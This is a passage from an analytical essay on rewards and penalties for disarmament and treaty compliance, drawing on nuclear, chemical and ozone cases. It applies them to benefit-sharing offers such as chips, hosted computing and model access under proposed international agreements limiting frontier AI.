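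The main difference from Ukraine is that North Korea could restart its reactor, whereas Ukraine could not get back warheads dismantled in Russia. North Korea's largest reward, the new reactors, was also due only after a long wait, so it received little of what it most wanted while the United States needed it to keep its promises. Still, the freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors.

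### Libya and Syria under threat

Libya's government approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the United States and Britain invaded Iraq. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for Libya's centrifuges, which enrich uranium. On 19 December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

The threat of invasion is hard to separate from the attraction of ending sanctions. Libya had been trying to escape its isolation for years, and had offered in 1999 to discuss its chemical weapons. The UN lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie and agreed to compensate the victims' families. American sanctions remained, and Libya needed the US government's approval to bring American oil companies back.

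Libya moved faster than its partners. In January 2004 American aircraft carried away its most sensitive nuclear equipment and documents, and Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions that year but did not restore full diplomatic relations or take Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism until 2006. Libya complained that the rewards were small and slow. In November 2009 it briefly held up a shipment to Russia of about 5 kg of highly enriched uranium, which was almost the last thing it had to bargain with.

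In March 2011, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was using his army to crush an uprising. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and a NATO air campaign helped the rebels overthrow him. They killed him in October. Gaddafi had expected his disarmament deal with the United States and Britain to make him safer, but both countries took part in the bombing. They had not signed a treaty promising never to attack Libya, and they were responding to a war rather than to Libya's old weapons programmes.

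Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons in 2013, two years after Gaddafi's death. In August that year, the army killed hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent, and President Barack Obama threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's main ally, proposed that Syria surrender the weapons instead. Syria applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention within days, and the United States called off the strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and weapons agents, and the last of this declared stock left the country in June 2014. Other governments paid most of the cost of removing and destroying it.

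The threat worked here, at least for the declared stockpile, because Syria could end it with a specific act that inspectors could confirm. Russia's involvement probably also helped persuade Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, that the United States would hold back. But Syria had not declared everything. Its forces used chlorine as a weapon from 2014 and sarin again in 2017, and the United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018. The deal also did not protect Assad from the rebels, who overthrew him in December 2024.

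A threat to attack a state unless it disarms also implies a promise not to attack if it does, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s. If the state expects an attack whatever it does, it has no reason to disarm and may have good reason to arm faster. Iran now presents its own position this way.

### Iran's deal and its collapse

In July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years (a bomb needs about 90 per cent) and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It also agreed to run about 5,000 centrifuges, down from roughly 19,000 installed, and to accept intrusive inspections. In return, it got relief from the sanctions that had cut its oil exports and frozen much of its money abroad, but no security assurance.

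By January 2016 Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, put most of its centrifuges into storage and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The sanctions were lifted only after the IAEA had confirmed these steps. Apart from filling the reactor core, Iran could reverse most of them. The United States could reverse its side even more easily, because a president only had to stop waiving the sanctions. Many foreign companies feared this and were slow to invest, so Iran gained less than it had hoped.

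President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran was keeping within the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year and then began to exceed them (The Washington Times, 2026). It was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021.

Trump began new talks with Iran in April 2025. Two days before a planned sixth round in June, Israel attacked Iran, and the United States then bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the Israeli attack began, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). More talks followed in February 2026, while the United States assembled its largest force of warships and aircraft in the region in decades. Associated Press' *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program* (2026) calls this build-up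 an effort to force Iran into a deal. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The memorandum had the same weakness as the 2015 deal, since a president could withdraw the waivers at any time. But it broke down over shipping instead. The United States resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July, accusing Iran of violating the terms on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and later turned mainly to economic pressure (TASS's *US waiting for Iran’s next move on ending war*).

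Inspectors have been unable to visit Iran's bombed sites since June 2025, so the IAEA does not know what happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. With further enrichment, that could be enough for up to ten weapons, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran says it will not admit inspectors until the war ends and its conditions are met. In November, Iran, Russia and China told the IAEA's board that full inspections also required credible guarantees against further attack, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Britain, France, Germany and the United States replied that a state cannot suspend its inspection agreement on its own.

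Iran also argues that inspections could put it in danger. Its mission in Vienna said in a note published by the state broadcaster IRIB News (2026) that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and would see what inspectors found. It said nothing would stop the United States from using this information to choose targets. The argument is convenient for a government that may have uranium to hide, but any state that fears an attack would have some reason to worry about showing inspectors where its most valuable facilities are.

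American policy has also made it hard for Iran to know what would end the pressure. Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. Later that month he suggested that Iran had until the new year to agree to one (CBS News' *Iran War Updates*). On 1 December he said he was not seeking a deal of any kind, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr (2026).

### Did Ukraine and Libya teach others not to disarm?

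Many people have concluded from these cases that giving up weapons is a mistake. Russia invaded Ukraine after it disarmed, NATO helped to overthrow Gaddafi after he disarmed, and nobody has invaded North Korea, which kept its programme. In March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said the Libyan deal had been a way of disarming the country before attacking it. North Korea objected angrily in 2018 when John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, suggested Libya as a model for its disarmament.

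Ukraine is a weaker example of a state giving up nuclear weapons than it looks, because it did not have a working nuclear force of its own. Pifer reports that Ukrainian troops guarded the warheads and ran the missile bases, but the Ukrainian and Russian governments both said that a launch needed orders from Russia as well as from Ukraine's president. Russia had also removed the firing devices from warheads in storage. American officials thought Ukraine might have been able to gain sole control in time, so the weapons had some potential value to it, but they were expensive to keep. The warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years, many were due to expire by the end of the 1990s, and Ukraine had no test site or industry to replace them. Ukrainian officials who studied the question soon after independence concluded that a nuclear force would cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions,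 at a time when the economy was collapsing.

Keeping the weapons would also have cut Ukraine off from the United States and Europe when it most needed their help, and might have provoked a crisis with Russia. The realistic alternative to disarming was therefore a poor and isolated Ukraine trying to build a weapons industry next door to Russia, and Ukraine might not have survived in that state until 2014. A few officials in the first Bush administration wanted Ukraine to keep nuclear weapons as protection against Russia, and the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued for this publicly in 1993. They were right about the threat, but Ukraine may not have had the means to do what they proposed.

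Libya gave up even less. Many of its centrifuge parts were still in boxes, and it was probably years from a bomb. Its mustard gas would not have stopped NATO's aircraft in 2011. If Libya had kept its nuclear programme, it might have had a weapon by then, but it might also have been attacked sooner.

The order of events also counts against the strongest version of the claim. North Korea tested its first two nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, before Gaddafi fell, so his fate can at most have hardened its position. Syria surrendered its declared chemical weapons in 2013, and Iran accepted the nuclear deal in 2015, a year after Russia took Crimea. Neither government can have believed that disarming always leads to disaster. North Korea's safety does not by itself prove that nuclear weapons protect a state, because the country could already shell Seoul and had China as an ally long before it had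 a bomb.

But a government deciding whether to disarm may not care much who held Ukraine's launch codes. It will see that the assurances failed, and it will probably ask for something stronger, such as allied troops on its territory or rewards it can keep if the deal breaks down. Persuading a state to disarm may therefore take more than it used to, even where it is still possible.

Iran's own experience is likely to matter more to its leaders than anyone else's. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, reports that the hardline Paydari Front called for withdrawal in October and argued that the recent wars proved Iran needed nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Some of this may be bargaining. Other Iranian politicians warned that leaving would only unite foreign governments against the country. On 1 November, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran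 was still a member of the treaty and keeping its commitments.

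## Do rewards for joining buy compliance, or only signatures?

Iraq, Libya and North Korea all worked secretly on nuclear weapons while members of the NPT. Most other members have never tried to build a bomb, but many had neither the means nor the wish to. Their record is therefore weak evidence that the treaty restrained them.

Governments choose which treaties to join, and their reasons for joining may also explain why they comply. Researchers call this a selection problem. If most members always meant to comply, comparing them with non-members will make a treaty look more effective than it is.

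Rewards are most useful when they bring in states that would otherwise have stayed out, but those states are also likely to find the restriction hardest to comply with. A treaty that recruits them may therefore have more cheating than one that attracts only willing states, even if it changes behaviour more.

### Treaties that ask for little

In the early 1990s, several scholars found that states generally kept their treaty promises with little enforcement. These scholars blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control, and recommended help and discussion rather than punishment. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom agreed that compliance was high but suspected that this was because most treaties were shallow, requiring little of their members. They compared such treaties to a school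 orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, perhaps because it has switched to easier music.

Their argument rests on a model of two countries that both charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other stops cooperating for a time as punishment. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Even if cheating would end cooperation for good, the largest cut the countries can sustain is about 37 per cent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement, so deeper agreements need heavier punishments.

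Several arms treaties fit this account. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, required both to reduce their missile launchers and bombers, but it would have let their total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly as they already planned. The START treaty of 1991, by contrast, cut warheads by about 40 per cent without special enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons it would have kept without the treaty. That is reasonable, but it makes their argument hard to disprove, because a change in what governments wanted could explain almost any demanding treaty that worked.

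They also consider the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified it. Like Barrett's explanations for the treaty's success, this argument fits rich countries better than developing ones, whose first limits had not yet taken effect in 1996.

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 demanded more of its members, and some cheated. The Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia were each about 20 per cent larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. In trade, by contrast, governments strengthened enforcement as they deepened their commitments. When they agreed in 1994 to lower more trade barriers, they also ended each country's power to veto rulings against it.

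### Do treaties screen states or constrain them?

The best-known attempt to separate the two effects concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. The IMF does not directly reward members for accepting or punish them for refusing, so the case shows what effect a promise can have without an inducement.

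Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) uses yearly data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations if they had accepted Article VIII, and in 76 per cent if they had not. But much of the change came before countries accepted. Among those that eventually did, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, starting about four years before acceptance. The IMF generally encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

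In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Her estimate allowed for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth. Von Stein also tried to allow for unmeasured ones, such as how strongly a government believed in open markets. She modeled the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together and found that, among signatories, the unexplained parts of the two decisions were related. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect to about 13 points, and she concluded that the commitment had little power of its own.

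Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen states and constrain the ones that sign. A government that expects to break a promise will usually avoid making it, which screens out some states. A government that has signed may still be tempted to break its promise in a crisis, but it now has a reputation to lose. Reforms before signing could also be partly an effect of the treaty, if governments make them because they plan to join. Von Stein had considered this possibility but doubted it, because restrictions became somewhat more common again a few years after signing, when a government protecting its reputation should have kept them off.

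Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the statistics. They reran von Stein's model without its correction for hidden differences, and the estimated effect a year after a country's last restriction rose only from 13 to 16 points. Most of the gap between von Stein's result and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, particularly how each model handled the time since the last restriction.

They then ran a different test, which matched periods in which a country signed with similar periods in which a country did not. Of 66 six-year periods with a signing in the fifth year, between 42 and 47 had a close match in past restrictions, economic conditions and signs of political will, such as membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 43 points.

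That range includes von Stein's 13, so the test does not show that her estimate was too low. Matching also cannot remove differences that nobody measured. The exchange makes it likely that the promise had some effect, but the size of that effect remains very uncertain. This evidence may also be a poor guide to weapons treaties, because banks and importers quickly notice when a government blocks foreign payments, whereas a weapons programme can stay secret for years.

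Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, tried to measure one of the hidden differences, each state's general attitude to treaty commitments. He estimated this from the treaties each state had joined, then compared states with similar attitudes. By this method, the UN convention on discrimination against women improved respect for women's rights, but the conventions on torture and on civil and political rights had no clear effect.

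### Can the reward spread the danger?

The NPT's main reward for joining is help with civilian nuclear technology. Such help can bring a country closer to a weapon, as Canada's reactor did for India, and it also trains scientists and engineers who could work on one.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the likelihood. He argues that civilian help makes a bomb seem cheaper and easier to build, which tempts leaders when they later face a threat.

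Selection is a problem here too. A government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors, as South Korea did in the early 1970s. The same ambition then leads to both the reactor deal and the weapons programme, although the reactor may still help the programme.

Most of this aid was not a reward for joining the NPT. In a separate article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann found that suppliers mainly used nuclear cooperation to strengthen useful relationships, and found very little sign that concern about the spread of weapons guided them.

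Help from the IAEA is closer to the treaty's own bargain. The agency's Technical Cooperation programme gives members equipment, training and advice, much of it for medicine and farming. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) calls the programme the most widely available source of nuclear assistance and notes that earlier research had ignored it. The paper found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and processing of reactor fuel) were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

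Even this programme was open to countries outside the NPT. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists aid that the IAEA paid to such countries between 1997 and 2007. It also lists recipients that had no full inspection agreement in force in 2007. The programme could therefore carry some of the risk of a reward without giving states much reason to join the treaty.

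*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is one of several challenges to these findings and responds directly to Fuhrmann. Kroenig had found in his own research that the danger came from a narrower class of help, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. If he is right, suppliers could offer reactors fairly safely as long as they withheld those plants.

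Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civilian cooperation may often slow a developing country's progress towards a bomb. Cooperation gives scientists more influence at home and more chances to work abroad, so a weapons programme may lose control of its best people, or they may leave. His main example is Yugoslavia under Tito, and a single country cannot show how common the effect is.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller finds that the link between nuclear power and weapons is overstated, although nuclear power does give a state more technical ability. A nuclear power programme attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons project easier to discover. It also leaves the country dependent on foreign fuel and equipment, so sanctions would hurt it more. His argument suggests that rewards work best when the recipient keeps needing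 them.

Probably no more than 30 countries have ever started a nuclear weapons programme, so the results of these studies can depend on how researchers classify a few doubtful cases. The aid could also be dangerous even if the treaty is useful. In 2016 Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the NPT and found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, after allowing for the attitudes that led states to join. The treaty's promises and inspections may have restrained states that the aid had made more capable. Offers to share AI technology with countries that accept limits would raise a similar problem.

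### How ozone treaty members handled two breaches

The Montreal Protocol has faced two serious breaches by large countries. In the first, Russia warned the other members in May 1995 that it could not stop producing and consuming CFCs by the 1 January 1996 deadline. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996) reports that Russia had done little to replace the chemicals, and had kept within its limits until then largely because its economy had collapsed and its factories were making less.

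Russia asked for up to five more years to comply, for money, and for no new limits on its exports. It had a real grievance, because it did not qualify for the fund that paid developing countries, although by some measures it was poorer than Brazil, which did. As an industrialised member, Russia was supposed to contribute, and it was more than $54 million behind on its payments.

In December 1995 the members recommended international funding for Russia's phase-out and limited its trade. Russia could keep exporting the chemicals to industrialised members in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, provided those countries did not resell them. The decision implied, without explicitly stating, that Russia could not export to other industrialised members. It did not formally suspend Russia's rights under the treaty. Russia objected and demanded a vote, but the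 meeting declared a consensus despite its objection.

The money came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund outside the treaty, which released it in stages. The first grant, of $8.6 million, was for replacing CFCs in aerosol cans. Russia had to answer questions from the treaty's compliance committee about its plans and data before the fund would release more. Werksman thought the investment would probably matter more to Russia than the vaguely worded trade limits. He added that if Russia had left the treaty, it would have lost export markets and annoyed governments whose help it needed.

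Russia ended CFC production in December 2000, after foreign donors also paid to close its factories. It had requested a five-year delay and took almost exactly that long. The other members did not get compliance on time, but they kept a major producer in the treaty, and it eventually complied.

Conditional funding had also worked on a smaller scale. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, describes how the compliance committee questioned countries that repeatedly failed to report their use of the chemicals. The committee invited 16 countries to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate, and half of those it questioned produced some data at or shortly before the meeting. Members threatened to withdraw funding from only one country, Mauritania, which responded almost at once.

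The second breach came to light in 2018, when atmospheric scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, even though countries had declared almost no production since 2010. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Campaigners had already found Chinese companies using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

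China had been paid to prevent this. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to give it $150 million to close its CFC factories. After the discovery, the Chinese government inspected foam makers, shut down illegal production and improved its monitoring. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The other members never formally found China in breach or restricted its trade.

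Exposure was probably enough because the culprits appear to have been private companies, and Beijing had little reason to protect them. It would have much more reason to protect a secret military programme. Scientists also detected the emissions without relying on China's own figures, because a gas that spreads through the atmosphere is unusually easy to measure from abroad.

### Penalties can also keep states out

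Downs and colleagues conclude that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. But a government deciding whether to join will consider that it might face the penalty itself, perhaps because its economy has collapsed, as Russia's had, or because other members accuse it falsely. Victor found that some members of the Montreal Protocol were reluctant to give the compliance committee more power because they were unsure whether they could meet the protocol's strict limits.

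States may also fear that a penalty will depend on politics rather than evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* reports that Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela accused governments of using the IAEA's aid programme as a political tool after its board cancelled or suspended some projects in Iran. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might help spread nuclear weapons. Members can enforce a treaty by withdrawing a reward, but the reward will be worth less to a state that has not yet joined if members seem likely to withdraw it unfairly.

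A simple 2026 model of AI developers' incentives shows how these pressures interact, though it uses invented numbers and covers companies, so it is not evidence of how states behave. A developer can join a scheme and follow its rules, join and secretly cheat, or stay out and get nothing. Membership is worth 0.48 (in billions of euros, for example), and following the rules costs 0.20. A cheat avoids that cost and gains another 0.35, but spends 0.10 on hiding its cheating. A cheat has a 50 per cent chance of being fined, and an honest member has a 6 per cent chance.

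If the fine is *F*, the average payoffs are:

- joining and following the rules: 0.28 − 0.06*F*
- joining and cheating: 0.73 − 0.50*F*
- staying out: 0

Honesty pays better than cheating only if the fine is above about 1.02. Joining honestly pays better than staying out only if the fine is below about 4.67. Any fine between these two figures works. The same formulas show how the range changes if inspectors become less reliable:

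| Chance of fining a cheat | Chance of fining an honest member | Fines that work |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 0.65 to 4.67 |
| 50% | 6% | 1.02 to 4.67 |
| 25% | 6% | 2.37 to 4.67 |
| 50% | 12% | 1.18 to 2.33 |
| 25% | 12% | None |

In the last row, a fine large enough to stop cheating would also drive honest developers away. Better detection allows smaller fines, and fewer false accusations make both joining and honesty more attractive. Honest developers will also accept the risk of a larger fine if membership is more valuable.

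States are harder to punish than companies because they can refuse to pay fines and can usually leave a treaty, so the most practical penalty is often to stop providing a benefit. This works only if the state still needs the benefit. Russia needed the next grant, but a state that has already received a reactor or a copy of an AI model may not need anything more.

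## What could be offered to states that accept limits on frontier AI?

An agreement limiting frontier AI could offer its members chips, money, protective technology, access to models, the use of chips in somebody else's data centre, or a vote on the rules. Suppliers can most easily withdraw the benefits that stay under their control. But many governments want their own AI to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, so the safest benefits to give may not be the ones those governments most want.

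Researchers call such offers benefit sharing. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) divide it into three kinds: sharing what developers need to build AI (such as chips, data and skilled people), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the profits. They find that some supporters want faster growth in poorer countries, some want those countries to be able to develop and regulate technology themselves, and some want to advance the foreign policy of the states that lead in AI. Using benefits to recruit treaty members mostly serves the foreign-policy aim and can conflict with the others. For example, a donor that mainly wanted to reduce poverty would not withhold medical software from a country because its government had refused to sign a treaty.

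### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a bargain with three parts. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to a common safety standard. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Members would also work together to keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The name echoes Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for nuclear energy.

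The United States and its democratic allies would lead, because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Most states willing to accept the terms could join, though O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies such as China should be included. Each recipient could choose from benefits including subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power for running them, training and cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

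O'Keefe asks fairly little of most members. Models without dangerous capabilities would fall outside the agreement, and members could release many of the others with safeguards. His main worry about the benefits is that a state might collect chips or a copy of a model and then leave the agreement but keep them.

### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants a much stricter agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a full treaty text that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, possibly for decades. It sets three training-compute thresholds:

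| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval in advance, and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |

Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because this research has cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

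The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others and could amend the treaty by consensus. Treaty members outside the council could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could change their obligations without their consent. They would give up the Vienna Convention's default protection against such changes.

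In return, members would mostly get permission to own, make and use large numbers of AI chips under supervision. The treaty's technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. The articles on chips do not set a price or oblige anyone to sell to a member. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join because they will come to understand the danger and because the United States and China will already be members, with benefits and sanctions as further encouragement.

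The penalties are more specific than the rewards. They start with trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage computers, seize chips or attack data centres in any state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it was a member. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, although many international lawyers accept that right only against an actual or imminent armed attack.

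The threat is formally against building superintelligence rather than against refusing to sign. But the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a non-member could risk attack for training a fairly ordinary model. A government that joined out of fear of attack might later argue that the threat made the treaty void.

### Which benefits can suppliers withhold or take back?

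The two proposals rely on different benefits, which vary in how well they would work as inducements:

| Benefit | Can members keep it from outsiders? | Can the supplier take it back? | Who would provide it? | Would it help a state exceed the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, while few countries make them | Only with the holder's cooperation, or by force | Chip companies | Yes, without supervision |
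| Hosted computing | Yes | Yes, immediately | Cloud companies | Only if the host allows it |
| Access to models | Only to models that are not public | Yes, unless the state has a copy | AI developers | Possibly, if the model can do AI research |
| Money and investment | Yes | Only future payments | Taxpayers, companies and investors | Only if the state can buy chips with it |
| Protective technology | Yes, but this may endanger members too | Services can be stopped, but copies cannot be recalled | Governments and developers | Sometimes |
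| Seats in the governing body | Yes | If the treaty allows it | The states already on it | No |

### How much training a gift of chips would allow

Access to advanced chips is the most obvious reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats it as a key incentive in all four arrangements it considers. One of these, a Secure Chips Agreement, would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless an international body had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Offering chips as a reward is difficult because a developer can train a model above the limit on the same chips a hospital uses to read scans.

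Suppose that a supplier gives a new member 10,000 chips, each able to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. They would cost about $310 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they work at 40 per cent of full speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could perform:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

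This is about thirty times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. The chips would reach the limit itself in less than three days. Scher and colleagues get an even shorter time, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that lets the chips run about twice as fast:

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
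| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

A gift of chips small enough to be safe without supervision, such as sixteen chips, might therefore satisfy a university department but would be too small to interest most governments. The problem would be less severe under a looser agreement. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the 10,000 chips in the example would need more than nine months to reach it.

Under the MIRI draft, the recipient would have to accept inspectors, cameras and possibly a remote off switch. The supplier could also connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training more than running a finished model, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. The recipient could still run its hospital software, but foreign officials could stop it. That makes the chips worth less to a government that wanted them for independence.

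To address O'Keefe's worry about states that leave, the MIRI draft would require a departing member to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The member might instead expel the inspectors, as North Korea did. A state with 10,000 chips could then reach the training limit within days, leaving other members very little time to respond. They would have more influence over a state that planned to stay for years, because it would need to replace its AI chips, which typically last only a few years.

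Offering chips could also encourage the competition that an agreement is supposed to stop. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that shared technology might bring a lagging state close enough to the leaders to think it could win a race it would otherwise have avoided.

### Hosted computing and access to models

A supplier can avoid most of these problems by keeping the chips and letting members use them over the internet. Dennis and colleagues point out that the supplier can then increase, reduce or end access, and that users do not have to buy expensive hardware. Governments could pool computing power, as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise it for developers in poorer countries. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use such offers, suggests letting other states use hosted chips to run existing models but not to train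 new ones.

Hosted computing would be a weak reason to join if non-members could rent it too. The MIRI draft would let them use supervised chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues mention a ban as an option. Without a ban, a state that stayed out could lose its chip imports but still rent much of the computing power it wanted them for.

Access to ordinary chatbots would also be a weak inducement, because most countries already have it. In January 2025 ChatGPT was available everywhere except seven UN member states (Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela) and parts of Ukraine. Users in more than 150 countries had also downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, according to a post summarising *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis), and nobody can withdraw those copies.

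Models that companies keep from the public, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos, would be more attractive. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to make such an offer safer. The supplier could provide a model for a single purpose, or one that is one to three generations old. It could also filter the answers, limit the speed or provide access only through an online connection that it can close. If governments kept the best systems secret, even an older model might be better than anything on sale. But the most valuable models may also be the most dangerous, and offering them would spread the abilities the agreement was meant to contain.

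A halt would make this offer less valuable over time. Members of the MIRI agreement could keep using existing models, but nobody could promise them access to steadily better general-purpose ones.

### Money, protective technology and votes

Money is easy to withhold from non-members, and recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. It would not directly help a state exceed the limits as long as suppliers controlled chip sales. To raise it, AI companies could pledge part of their profits, governments could tax them, or an international fund could buy their shares and distribute the dividends. But shareholders would probably object, and according to Dennis and colleagues, some leading developers were reportedly losing money.

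Existing funding is small compared with what a large offer would need. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved less than $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology, about a fortieth of the price of the 10,000 chips in the example.

Limits on AI could also reduce the income that members had promised to share. This would be a minor problem under Chips for Peace, which lets companies keep developing models that meet its safety standards. Under a halt lasting decades, companies would sell only the AI they already had, and a promise to share the wealth from future AI would be worth much less.

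Almost every state could use protective technology, such as systems that detect new diseases or find weaknesses in a hospital's computers. But it would be a poor inducement, because members would often have good reason to share it with everyone, so a threat to withhold it would not be very credible. A disease that one country detects late can spread to others, and criminals can use badly protected computers in one country to attack another. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China because it wants to prevent collisions. Some protective technology is also risky to share, because software that finds weaknesses for defenders can find them for attackers.

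A seat on the governing body costs little money, but its value depends on how much influence it carries. *Sharing the AI Windfall* counts a seat with real decision-making rights as sharing power, which, unlike sharing benefits, changes the balance between the giver and the receiver. The MIRI draft gives ordinary members very little power. O'Keefe wants the states likely to receive benefits to be well represented from the start and to say which benefits they want.

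### Promises that companies would have to keep

Private companies own most of the chips, data centres and models that governments would promise in an AI treaty. The US government can stop Nvidia from selling chips abroad, but it would probably have to pay for any chips it wanted to give away. Congress would have to approve the money, and it was reluctant even to fund the fuel oil promised to North Korea. O'Keefe also warns that arms control bodies have persistently struggled for funding.

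Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, add that companies see little profit and considerable regulatory risk in poorer countries. They also argue that arrangements described as "sharing" can amount to dependence. In global health, for example, poorer countries have given researchers access to genetic material and usually received few of the resulting medical products. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect benefit sharing, if it continues as it is, to strengthen the United States and China rather than the countries it is supposed to help.

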